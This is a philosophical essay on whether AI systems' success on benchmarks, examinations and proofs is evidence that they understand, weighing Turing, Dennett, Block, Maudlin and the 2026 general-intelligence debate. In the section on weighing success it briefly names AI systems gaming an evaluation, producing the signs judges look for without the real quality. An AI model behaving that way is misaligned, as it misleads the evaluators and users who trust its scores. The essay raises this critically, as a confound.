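# Whether success at tasks is evidence that an AI system understands

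## What success, evidence and understanding mean here

Philosophers have long asked whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system understands what it is doing. The question is now also practical, because doctors, lawyers and teachers have to decide how far to trust such systems. Most people judge by results. If a program passes a law examination or proves a theorem, they conclude that it understands the law or the mathematics. The strength of that inference depends on what understanding is, which philosophers dispute, and on how easily a system without understanding could have produced the same results.

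*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, so for two seconds it returns about 19.6 metres. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gives the correct answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION scores lower because its formula leaves out air friction, which the observed distances reflect.

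Two scientists accept both scores but disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP does, because performance on the assessment is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because its formula captures how distance depends on time, which LOOK-UP's table leaves implicit at best.

The dispute is about how a score relates to understanding. Success *constitutes* understanding if understanding simply is that success. Scoring more goals constitutes winning a football match in this way, so a team that outscores its opponents cannot lose. Success is *evidence* of understanding if it only makes understanding more probable, as a fever makes an infection more probable. A doctor still has to consider other causes, because a person can have a fever without an infection. AI researchers usually measure understanding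 by performance on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues observe that these researchers often leave unclear which of the two relations they have in mind.

### Abilities and internal models

Most philosophers agree that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, which is more than knowing separate facts about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can apparently know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing very little about why it rains or when it will stop. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists in.

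On an *ability-based account*, understanding is the ability to do certain things across a range of cases. The philosopher Alison Hills calls this ability "cognitive control". For example, someone may believe that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but only because another person told them so. On this view, they understand why giving is right only if they can also use the connection between that reason and the conclusion, such as by drawing further inferences from it.

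Dr Benchmark holds a crude version of this view. A more careful ability theorist would credit EQUATION with understanding but not LOOK-UP. If both programs are given a time that is missing from the table, such as 2.37 seconds, only EQUATION returns a distance. Researchers call success on cases that differ from those in a system's training *generalisation*, and an ability theorist who takes this into account can distinguish the two programs without looking inside either.

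On this account, a score shows only part of the ability itself, so even ability theorists mostly use scores as evidence of something wider. Researchers who report that a system does well on a set of reasoning puzzles usually mean that it can reason, not just that it understands those puzzles. How much wider an ability they can infer is hard to say. Chen and colleagues point out that if EQUATION makes a run of good predictions for objects in a vacuum, it might be credited with understanding falling objects in general, or just medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

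The sample can also understate what a system can do. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system is capable of, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misreads the question. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give a parallel case for a large language model, which is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to be useful in conversation. Before that further training, a model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

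On a *model-based account*, understanding consists in having the right internal representations or processes, and a score can only be indirect evidence of them. EQUATION explicitly represents the dependence between time and distance, while LOOK-UP does not, however many inputs the two programs answer identically. Ned Block and John Searle famously tried to make the same point about conversation. Block imagined a machine that converses from stored replies, and Searle imagined a man who answers Chinese messages by following a rule book.

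In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) defend a version of the model-based view on practical grounds. A doctor consults an AI model about a puzzling patient and learns that it scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. A model could reach that score while relying heavily on shortcuts. She could check its record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what is causing the disease, and that is what she wanted the model to tell her. Queloz and Beckmann argue that only something that persists from case to case can support trust in a new one, so she needs to know about the process that produces the model's answers. An ability theorist can reply that testing the model on a well-chosen range of hard cases would reveal the same thing. This reply is persuasive when someone can specify the range in advance, but the doctor cannot.

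*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real counterpart to the falling-object programs, a neural network trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were nearly perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described these new predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search never recovered that law, and it found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. It did recover the law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

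Networks of this kind don't always fail in this way. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the result depended on how much of the orbit the network took as input. Networks given long stretches learned a model like that of Johannes Kepler, who described the geometry of orbits, while those given only two positions learned a Newtonian one. Both studies used small, specially built networks, so they show that a network can make excellent predictions without grasping the underlying law, but not how often this happens in the large systems that people use.

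The model-based account also faces difficulties, because its defenders have to say which internal properties matter and how to detect them. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple program that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. But a system may contain a representation that it doesn't use. We would hesitate to say that someone understands gravitation if their brain encoded Newton's law but they regularly misapplied it. Researchers therefore also try an *intervention*, in which they change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. Some philosophers combine the accounts and require both the representation and the ability to use it.

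### Causal history and conscious experience

Either account can add two further conditions. One is that the system acquired its model or ability in the right way. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On such a view, this counts as classifying the picture as strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. The condition matters most in debates about language. Some philosophers hold that a language model can refer to Napoleon because the people who wrote its training text belonged to an unbroken chain of speakers leading back to him. Critics reply that reference also requires sensory contact with the world, or an intention to communicate, and that language models have neither.

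Philosophers have debated the same condition for people. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a dyslexic reader with a history book full of errors who, by sheer luck, misreads every error as the truth. Kvanvig thinks the reader could come to understand the history. Duncan Pritchard and others think understanding can't come from that kind of luck and requires a reliable source. If they are right, a test score alone could not settle whether someone understands, because a lucky reader and a careful one would give the same answers.

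The other condition is conscious experience. It is most plausible when the thing to be understood is itself an experience, as when a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. It hardly applies to understanding how objects fall, and there is no accepted way to measure conscious experience in a machine. The feeling of understanding is not a good guide either. People often feel sure that they understand how a helicopter achieves lift and turn out to be badly wrong, and the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, avoids the impasse by distinguishing two kinds of understanding. He credits current language models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately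 across tasks, but denies that they have embodied, experiential understanding. A task score is evidence about functional understanding but hardly any evidence about the experiential kind.

### Which system, and understanding of what

Chen and colleagues write the question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding, and they insist that both be specified. S could be language models as a class, one trained model, that model aided by a search engine or a human prompter, or the model and its helpers as a unit. These can score very differently. Lin reports that GeneGPT, a language model with access to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who cites the 0.83 as evidence that "the AI" understands genomics has to decide whether the AI includes the databases.

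Help from people makes success harder to interpret in the same way. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which physicians with access to the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A later trial used the same cases but had the clinician and the model assess each case separately before the model combined the two assessments. Clinicians then scored 82 to 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Both trials used the same model, so a difference between their results isn't evidence that it understood more medicine in one of them.

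T also has to be specified carefully. "Language" may mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system might grasp one without the other. Understanding also comes in degrees. On a model-based account, a system that has Newton's laws understands planetary motion more deeply than one that has only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's but not the reverse. Saying that a system understands something is therefore shorthand for saying that it understands a particular thing well enough for some purpose.

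### Three kinds of outcome

*Outcome-based performance* is how well a system's outputs do on some measure of results, whatever process produced them. There are three main kinds of measure, and a system can succeed without understanding in a different way on each.

Some measures of success are people's judgments, as when a judge decides whether a conversation partner is human or a user marks an answer as helpful. In training on human feedback, developers also use such ratings to adjust a model so that it produces more of the answers people rate highly. Lin stresses that this changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than merely placing a filter over them. A high rating may thus reflect what the model knows, or what it has learned about raters.

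Other measures compare answers with a key or use a machine to check them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe benchmarks that use a key as standardised questions, each with a single correct response called the "ground truth". Early benchmarks of language understanding quickly stopped being useful because models scored close to 100% on them sooner than the benchmarks' makers had expected. A proof checker is stricter, since it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. A system's charm doesn't affect its results under either method, but a system can get full marks against a key with answers it has merely stored.

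The remaining measures are effects on the people a system serves, such as whether a patient's symptoms ease or a pupil does better the following term. People often care most about these effects, but they are the least direct evidence of the system's understanding. Patients sometimes recover unaided, and pupils have other teachers, so the improvement may have other causes. A comparison group can show that the system caused the improvement, but not that it did so by understanding anyone.

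### How much a success should count

Once success counts as evidence, probability theory gives a rule for weighing it. Write U for "the system understands the target", with the system, the target and the account of understanding all fixed beforehand. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

P(U | success) / P(not U | success) = [P(success | U) / P(success | not U)] × [P(U) / P(not U)]

The last factor is the prior odds, which measure how probable understanding was before the result. The factor in square brackets before it is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the system understands divided by its probability if the system does not.

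Suppose, for illustration, that the prior odds that a system understands are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. Suppose also that a system with understanding would succeed at the task with probability 0.9, rather than 1, because competence does not always show in performance. If a system without understanding would succeed with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 9, and success raises the odds of understanding to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69. If a system without understanding would succeed with probability 0.6, the ratio is only 1.5, and success raises the probability of understanding to 0.27.

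| Probability of success without understanding | Likelihood ratio of a success | Probability of understanding after a success | Probability of understanding after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The system succeeds in every row of the third column, and the successes look equally impressive. They differ only in how easily something other than understanding could have produced them. An easy test can still be informative when a system fails it, as the third row shows.

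Repeated successes add less evidence when they share a cause. If each success has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, ten independent successes would raise the probability that the system understands from 0.20 to about 0.94. But if whatever produced the first success also guarantees the other nine, the ten together count for no more than one. This is common with benchmarks, whose questions tend to resemble each other.

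The rule also shows where philosophical positions differ. Someone who thinks that success on the test constitutes understanding gives success without understanding a probability of zero, so a pass proves understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience, and is certain that no machine has it, starts with odds of zero, which no result can change. Everyone in between has to estimate the probability of success without understanding, and the estimate may differ between people and machines. GPT-4 has scored within the top 10% on the American bar examination. For a law student, such a score is good evidence of legal understanding, because it plausibly reflects relevant knowledge and experience. Chen and colleagues note that the model's score reflects no real-world legal experience, and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the examination tests in human candidates.

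Several things can raise that probability for an AI system. The answers may be in its training data. Ratings may reflect a *style effect*, the part of a rating that depends on length, formatting, tone or confidence rather than content. They may also reflect an *expectation effect*, a change in judgement caused by the judge's beliefs about the source when the text stays the same. The system may also be *gaming* the evaluation, producing the signs that judges look for without having the quality those signs are meant to indicate.

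## The argument that success reveals understanding

Nobody can observe another person's understanding directly, so a teacher judges whether a pupil understands fractions by what the pupil can do with them. The main argument for crediting machines with understanding starts from this practice. Since 1950, the argument's defenders have stated it more carefully, and the successes they cite have become much more impressive.

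### Turing's appeal to how we treat other people

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described an "imitation game", now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often choose wrongly. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed asking instead whether a digital computer could do well at this game.

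Turing defended judging machines by their conversation against an objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that anyone who insisted on this would have to doubt other people's minds too, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts. In practice, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". The argument has two premises: we credit other people with thought because of how they behave, and it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine. If both are true, we should also credit a machine with thought if it converses as well as a person.

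Turing also compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the writer answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. With each question the examiner changes one element and asks what follows, so a student who had only memorised a commentary would soon be unable to answer. If understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, these are the right questions to test for it.

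The premise that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour alone is open to doubt. We also know that strangers have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did. And the polite convention of assuming that other people understand may be worth keeping even where the evidence for it is weak.

Turing may not have meant the test as evidence at all. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot cites a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that someone who discovers the rules behind its behaviour may stop regarding it as intelligent. Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, our responses to a machine partly determine whether it is intelligent, which would make success with judges part of what intelligence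 is. But a doctor who relies on the machine needs to know whether its next diagnosis will be sound, and other people's reactions to it do not settle that.

### Moor's inductive version

The philosopher James Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, treated the Turing test as a source of inductive evidence. He repeated the point in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), where he denied that the test is an operational definition of intelligence, which would equate being intelligent with passing the test. He held that if a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have good enough reason to infer that it was intelligent. According to Proudfoot, Moor took this inference to be about the machine's inner information processes.

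If passing a test is treated as evidence of understanding, later results can overturn earlier ones. Suppose that a system has a prior probability of 0.20 of understanding a subject, and that it would pass a test with probability 0.9 if it understood and 0.3 if it did not. A pass raises the probability of understanding to 0.43. If the system then fails a second, independent test with the same pass probabilities, the probability drops to about 0.10, below the initial 0.20. Someone who defined understanding as passing the test would have to say that the system understood the subject when it passed and did not when it failed.

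Moor's version also doesn't require us to call a machine intelligent if it passes by looking up stored replies. Proudfoot objects that we learn nothing from it about what intelligence is, except that success in the game indicates it. The objection is fair, but a test can provide evidence of intelligence without explaining what intelligence is, just as a thermometer provides useful evidence of fever without explaining what a fever is. We still need an independent account of understanding before we can estimate how probable success would be with and without it. The main candidates are the ability-based and model-based accounts.

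### Dennett on short conversations

In *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted as Dennett 2004), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known explanation of how a few minutes of typing could be evidence of something as broad as thought. He imagined a quick test of whether a city is great, in which a visitor must be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch, all on a randomly chosen day. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them on a random day almost certainly offers thousands of other things that the visitor did not check.

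Dennett thought that unrestricted conversation works in the same way. The interrogator may ask about anything, from a joke to a point of law, without advance notice. To do well even briefly, the machine therefore needs competence far beyond the questions it happens to receive. For example, if a system can handle a fraction c of all the questions an interrogator might ask, and the interrogator draws n of them at random, the chance that it handles every one is cⁿ. With 20 questions, that chance is about one in a million for a system that can handle half of all possible questions, about 1% for one that can handle 80%, and about 36% for one that can handle 95%.

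The calculation depends on the questions being hard to predict. Dennett himself pointed out that the chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, could get the town onto his list by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. A quick test is informative only if nobody prepares for it specifically, and a developer can prepare for an interrogator who keeps to small talk.

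Success on even a perfect sample of questions would establish only wide competence. Dennett's argument is nearly complete on an ability-based account, where wide competence of the right kind is understanding. A model-based account also requires an inference from the competence to what produces it.

### The 2026 argument for general intelligence

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues revived Turing's argument and answered yes. They define general intelligence as having enough breadth of cognitive ability (across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within those domains). People are the clearest examples. A pocket calculator lacks general intelligence, even though it is far better than any person at arithmetic.

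Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, from a philosophy news site, quotes the article at length. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We infer other people's general intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
2. We should judge artificial systems in the same way.
3. Current language models show more than we ask of an individual person.
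4. General intelligence is the best explanation of what they do.

The researchers conclude that current language models have general intelligence. Their last step is an *inference to the best explanation*, in which they accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Doctors reason this way when they diagnose a disease from a group of symptoms. The researchers do not rely on one decisive test, and they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

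The researchers sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty, which Erika Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The first tier, the level of the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, covers gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman tier, consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 the researchers said the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They did not think the third was necessary, because hardly any people reach it either.

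Much of the article answers objections. Critics say that models state falsehoods with confidence, and the researchers reply that people also have false memories and biases. Critics also object that models have no bodies, but the researchers argue that we would credit intelligence to an alien who spoke to us only by radio. Models seldom act unless a user prompts them, but the researchers compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone consulted it. Models also need far more examples than children do, but the researchers point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took one year.

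These replies vary in quality. The philosopher Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that some researchers think general intelligence requires the capacity to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the oracle comparison assumes they are wrong. The chess reply is right that slow learning does not make a player weaker. But a system's success is weaker evidence of understanding when it has read more, because a question is then more likely to resemble something it has already seen.

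The replies mostly remove reasons for denying that models are intelligent. The positive case rests on the claim that intelligence best explains their performance.

### From general intelligence to understanding

The *Nature* article's conclusion is about general intelligence, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a given subject. A generally intelligent person may not understand contract law, and on some accounts a narrow program might understand falling objects and nothing else. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the article, argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

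Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the definition is too broad. Defining gold as a yellow metal does not help show that a nugget is gold, because pyrite is a yellow metal too. Likewise, Feser says, a definition based on performance cannot distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that concluding it does know the law requires a further inference.

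Critics often say that language models lack a *world model*, an internal representation of how things work. In the article, the researchers reply that any system has one if it can work out how things would go under other conditions. On that definition, a system that answered questions about what would happen if something changed, and answered them well, would have a world model. Such questions are also a good test of whether someone grasps how the parts of a subject depend on one another, so the definition would help connect success at tasks to understanding.

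A defender of the model-based account will not accept that definition, but can still treat the answers as evidence of understanding. The difference between definition and evidence matters in cases like the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits, which predicted positions well without learning Newton's law.

An argument about understanding, as opposed to general intelligence, would therefore need premises like these:

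1. The system succeeds on a wide range of unfamiliar questions about a particular subject, including questions about what would change if part of it were different.
2. It would probably succeed in this way if it understood the subject.
3. It would probably not succeed in this way by any other means available to it.

Given a reasonable prior probability that the system understands the subject, these premises make it likely that it does. Few people dispute the second premise. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing has means of succeeding that a person lacks.

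### What we know about how the system was made

The philosopher Tim Maudlin developed this objection in a reply to the *Nature* article, posted at Daily Nous and again in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. He agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour by inference to the best explanation, but he argues that such an inference should use all the available information, and behaviour is only part of it. We understand intelligence first from our own case, and we attribute it to others when we have reason to believe they produce their behaviour in an appropriately similar way. Knowing that an answer came from a person with a normal brain and no phone gives us a reason to credit that person with intelligence. In Maudlin's view, giving weight to this fact is ordinary good reasoning, not a bias against machines.

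He compares the case to buying fruit. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that something in a grocery shop grew on a plant. If the shopper learns that many people have worked hard to make convincing imitations, and that some may be on the shelf, appearance becomes weaker evidence and a glance is no longer enough.

We can put Maudlin's point in terms of the likelihood ratio by adding K, which stands for everything we know about the system's origin and workings:

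P(success | U, K) / P(success | not U, K)

Suppose that a student and a language model give identical answers in a law examination, and that each would do so with probability 0.9 if they understood the law. A student without understanding might manage it with probability 0.05, and a model without understanding with probability 0.6. The ratio is then 18 for the student and 1.5 for the model. If both start with a 0.20 probability of understanding, the same answers raise it to 0.82 for the student and to only 0.27 for the model. (The figures are only illustrative.)

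This is a good objection to the second premise of the *Nature* argument if that premise means that identical behaviour should always carry identical weight. It is compatible with judging people and machines by the same rule, since the calculation uses one rule for both.

One of the defenders' answers is that K also contains facts that favour the machine. A system without understanding is much less likely to solve a new problem when nobody has published anything close to a solution. Maudlin has shown that a system's origin matters, but not how probable success without understanding is in a given case.

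Defenders can also ask what counts as an appropriately similar process. Maudlin accepts that we do not know how our own brains produce intelligent behaviour, which makes it hard to say which similarities matter. He would be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien with understanding, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Evolution has certainly produced understanding at least once, and we have less experience of what training a network produces, but this does not show that training cannot produce understanding.

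Another commenter asked Maudlin whether excellent results alone could persuade him that a system unlike us was intelligent. He said no, because a large enough table of stored answers could produce the same results with no intelligence. He added that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but he took language models as proof that a smaller unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

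Feser goes further than Maudlin and denies that we are comparing explanations at all. However good the show, we know that the magicians Penn and Teller perform no real magic, because we know they use sleight of hand and illusion. Feser thinks we know the same about AI, because computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. The comparison is less apt for systems that learn. A magician designs every step of a trick, whereas developers choose a training method and the network learns its own way of doing the task. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* researchers, told Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how these models' abilities emerged. Feser would reply that no such account could matter, since any computer program only manipulates symbols. His case would then depend entirely on that general claim about computers, which John Searle defended with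 his thought experiment about the man with the rule book.

### Similar answers from different processes

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen, but few of us would conclude that they had an abstract concept of a person or could reason flexibly about people.

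Their main evidence about language models comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi. The study compared six language models' judgements of news outlets with expert ratings and with the judgements of non-experts. The models and the non-experts followed the same procedure. They chose criteria, gathered material from an outlet's website, judged how reliable the outlet was and explained their judgement, so the researchers could compare the reasons given as well as the verdicts.

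The models and people often reached the same final verdicts, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that the models relied on systematically different criteria. They differed most clearly on politically controversial outlets with mixed or incomplete evidence. People often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, citing a lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to classify the same outlets confidently, even when the material contained explicit signs of uncertainty. The researchers call this pattern "epistemia", the replacement of real evaluation by what sounds plausible.

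The study is good evidence against inferring matching judgement from matching verdicts alone. Anyone who saw only the verdicts would have missed a difference that matters in practice, because a reader needs to know when the evidence about a source is too thin to support a view. The study also fits the definition of understanding used here, since someone who grasps how a conclusion depends on evidence should become less confident when the evidence gets weaker.

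However, Loru and colleagues found the difference by examining more of the outputs, namely the criteria, the explanations and the response to uncertainty. A defender of the argument from success can therefore treat the study as a reason to set harder tests, not to distrust tests in general. If a later model lowered its confidence whenever the evidence weakened, critics would have to count this in its favour to be consistent.

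The comparison of criteria also needs care, because a model's explanation of its verdict may not describe the process that produced it. The same is true of people, who often justify a judgement after making it. Even if the processes differ, the model may still understand something, just as one mathematician may understand a theorem through pictures and another through algebra. To show a lack of understanding, the critics need to show that the model's process ignores something the right answer depends on. The evidence about confidence comes closer to showing this than the evidence about criteria.

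### The proofs of autumn 2026

The dispute over *Nature*'s article also covered mathematics. By early 2026, language models had solved several of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, said that these results mainly reflected an ability to search through existing techniques quickly and recombine them.

They had good reason to say so at the time. A January 2026 paper, quoted by a commenter at Leiter Reports, examined a group of AI solutions to Erdős problems. Some earlier solutions announced as new turned out to be in the literature already, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper was enough to solve one problem. The researchers thought the right expert could easily have resolved any of the open questions in their study. Another commenter went further and said there was no reason to expect original proofs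 from language models at all, because they can only fill in gaps between things they have seen.

That prediction failed within the year. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, long a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

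Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI. Leading experts had tried to solve these problems for decades, so the right expert could not easily have solved any of them. By any ordinary standard, these results belong in the third tier of the *Nature* argument, a tier that its defenders had said they did not need.

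A critic can still object that even a new construction combines older ideas. Turing considered a version of this objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work did not come from what they had been taught or from following well-known general principles. If "recombination" includes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, it also includes most of what human mathematicians do, so it doesn't distinguish a system that understands from one that doesn't. Moshkovitz's remark is evidence that the proof is not recombination in a narrower sense, such as applying a known technique to a similar problem.

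The proofs also rule out some other ways to succeed without understanding. Aaronson notes that OpenAI released a version of the Unique Games proof in Lean, a language for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check. The result of the check does not depend on the proof's length, confidence or tone, or on who wrote it, so neither style nor a reader's expectations can explain why the proof passed. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but the statement is far shorter than the proof, and specialists can read it closely. The system also could not have retrieved a stored answer, because mathematicians would have noticed a published proof of such a famous conjecture.

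Blind search is not a plausible explanation either. A proof with 100 steps and ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. Something in the system must direct it towards the few that work. OpenAI dates the local smoothing proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day, which suggests that the checker did not provide this direction.

Defenders of the argument will say that the best explanation of this direction is a grasp of how the mathematical objects depend on one another. Alternatively, the model may have learned an enormous number of habits about which moves tend to succeed, without any organised picture of the subject. This second explanation becomes harder to believe as the constructions become more original, but a correct proof does not exclude it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company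 gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, and that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. The use of a single prompt for most problems counts against the critics' claim that models depend extensively on human help. But the successes were selected from thousands of attempts, so we should not treat each proof as though it were the only problem the model had tried.

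A finished proof is also just one output, whereas understanding a proof involves knowing why it works. A mathematician who understands a proof can say which step would fail without a given assumption, whether the construction would work for a related problem, and which parts are routine. In Turing's viva voce, the examiner asks questions of this kind about a sonnet. An examiner could ask the model questions like these about its own proof, and good answers would be further evidence that it understands the mathematics. Good answers would be weaker evidence of understanding in subjects such as medicine or law, where no checker can confirm each step.

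## Lookup tables and the Chinese room

Block's machine with its stored replies (1981) and Searle's man with the rule book (1980) apparently converse well without understanding. If so, success in conversation does not constitute understanding. People often conflate the two thought experiments, but Block's conclusion concerns one kind of program and Searle's concerns every program, so facts about how real systems work affect the two conclusions differently.

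### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first strengthens the view he wants to refute. The result of a test that relies on a judge depends on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines, fooled people in short conversations by picking out key words and imitating a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block therefore removes the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that we can define a sensible reply. He also considers what a system can do rather than what it does, because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, is still intelligent.

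On the improved view, intelligence (in the sense of having thought or reason) is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. This view avoids the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour. An actor can pretend to be in pain, for example, but it is hard to see how anyone could keep up a pretence of intelligence in reply to any remark at all without being intelligent. Block designed his machine to do exactly that:

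1. The programmers fix the length of the test, say one hour. Nobody can type more than a certain number of sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. They list all of these conversations and keep every one in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
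3. They record the conversations they have kept.
4. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

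The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types during the hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its replies also matters.

Block allows that an intelligent system may work differently from us. If Martians wrote for our journals and traded with us, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds turned out to work on different principles. He rules out only processing as simple as his machine's, and he admits that he cannot say exactly what the missing "richness" is. His argument does not depend on the causal-history condition that some accounts of understanding add, because a recording that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just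 as unintelligent.

An ability theorist might reply that the machine lacks an ability people have, since it cannot respond after the hour is up. Block answers that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. The theorist can then say that people could carry on if they had more time and memory, whereas the machine could not. Block accepts this, but points out that this reply distinguishes how a person processes language from how much memory they have, and so already refers to internal processes. That is a serious problem for a behaviourist, who wants to define intelligence without mentioning such processes. It is less serious for someone who thinks understanding is an ability and accepts evidence about that ability from any source.

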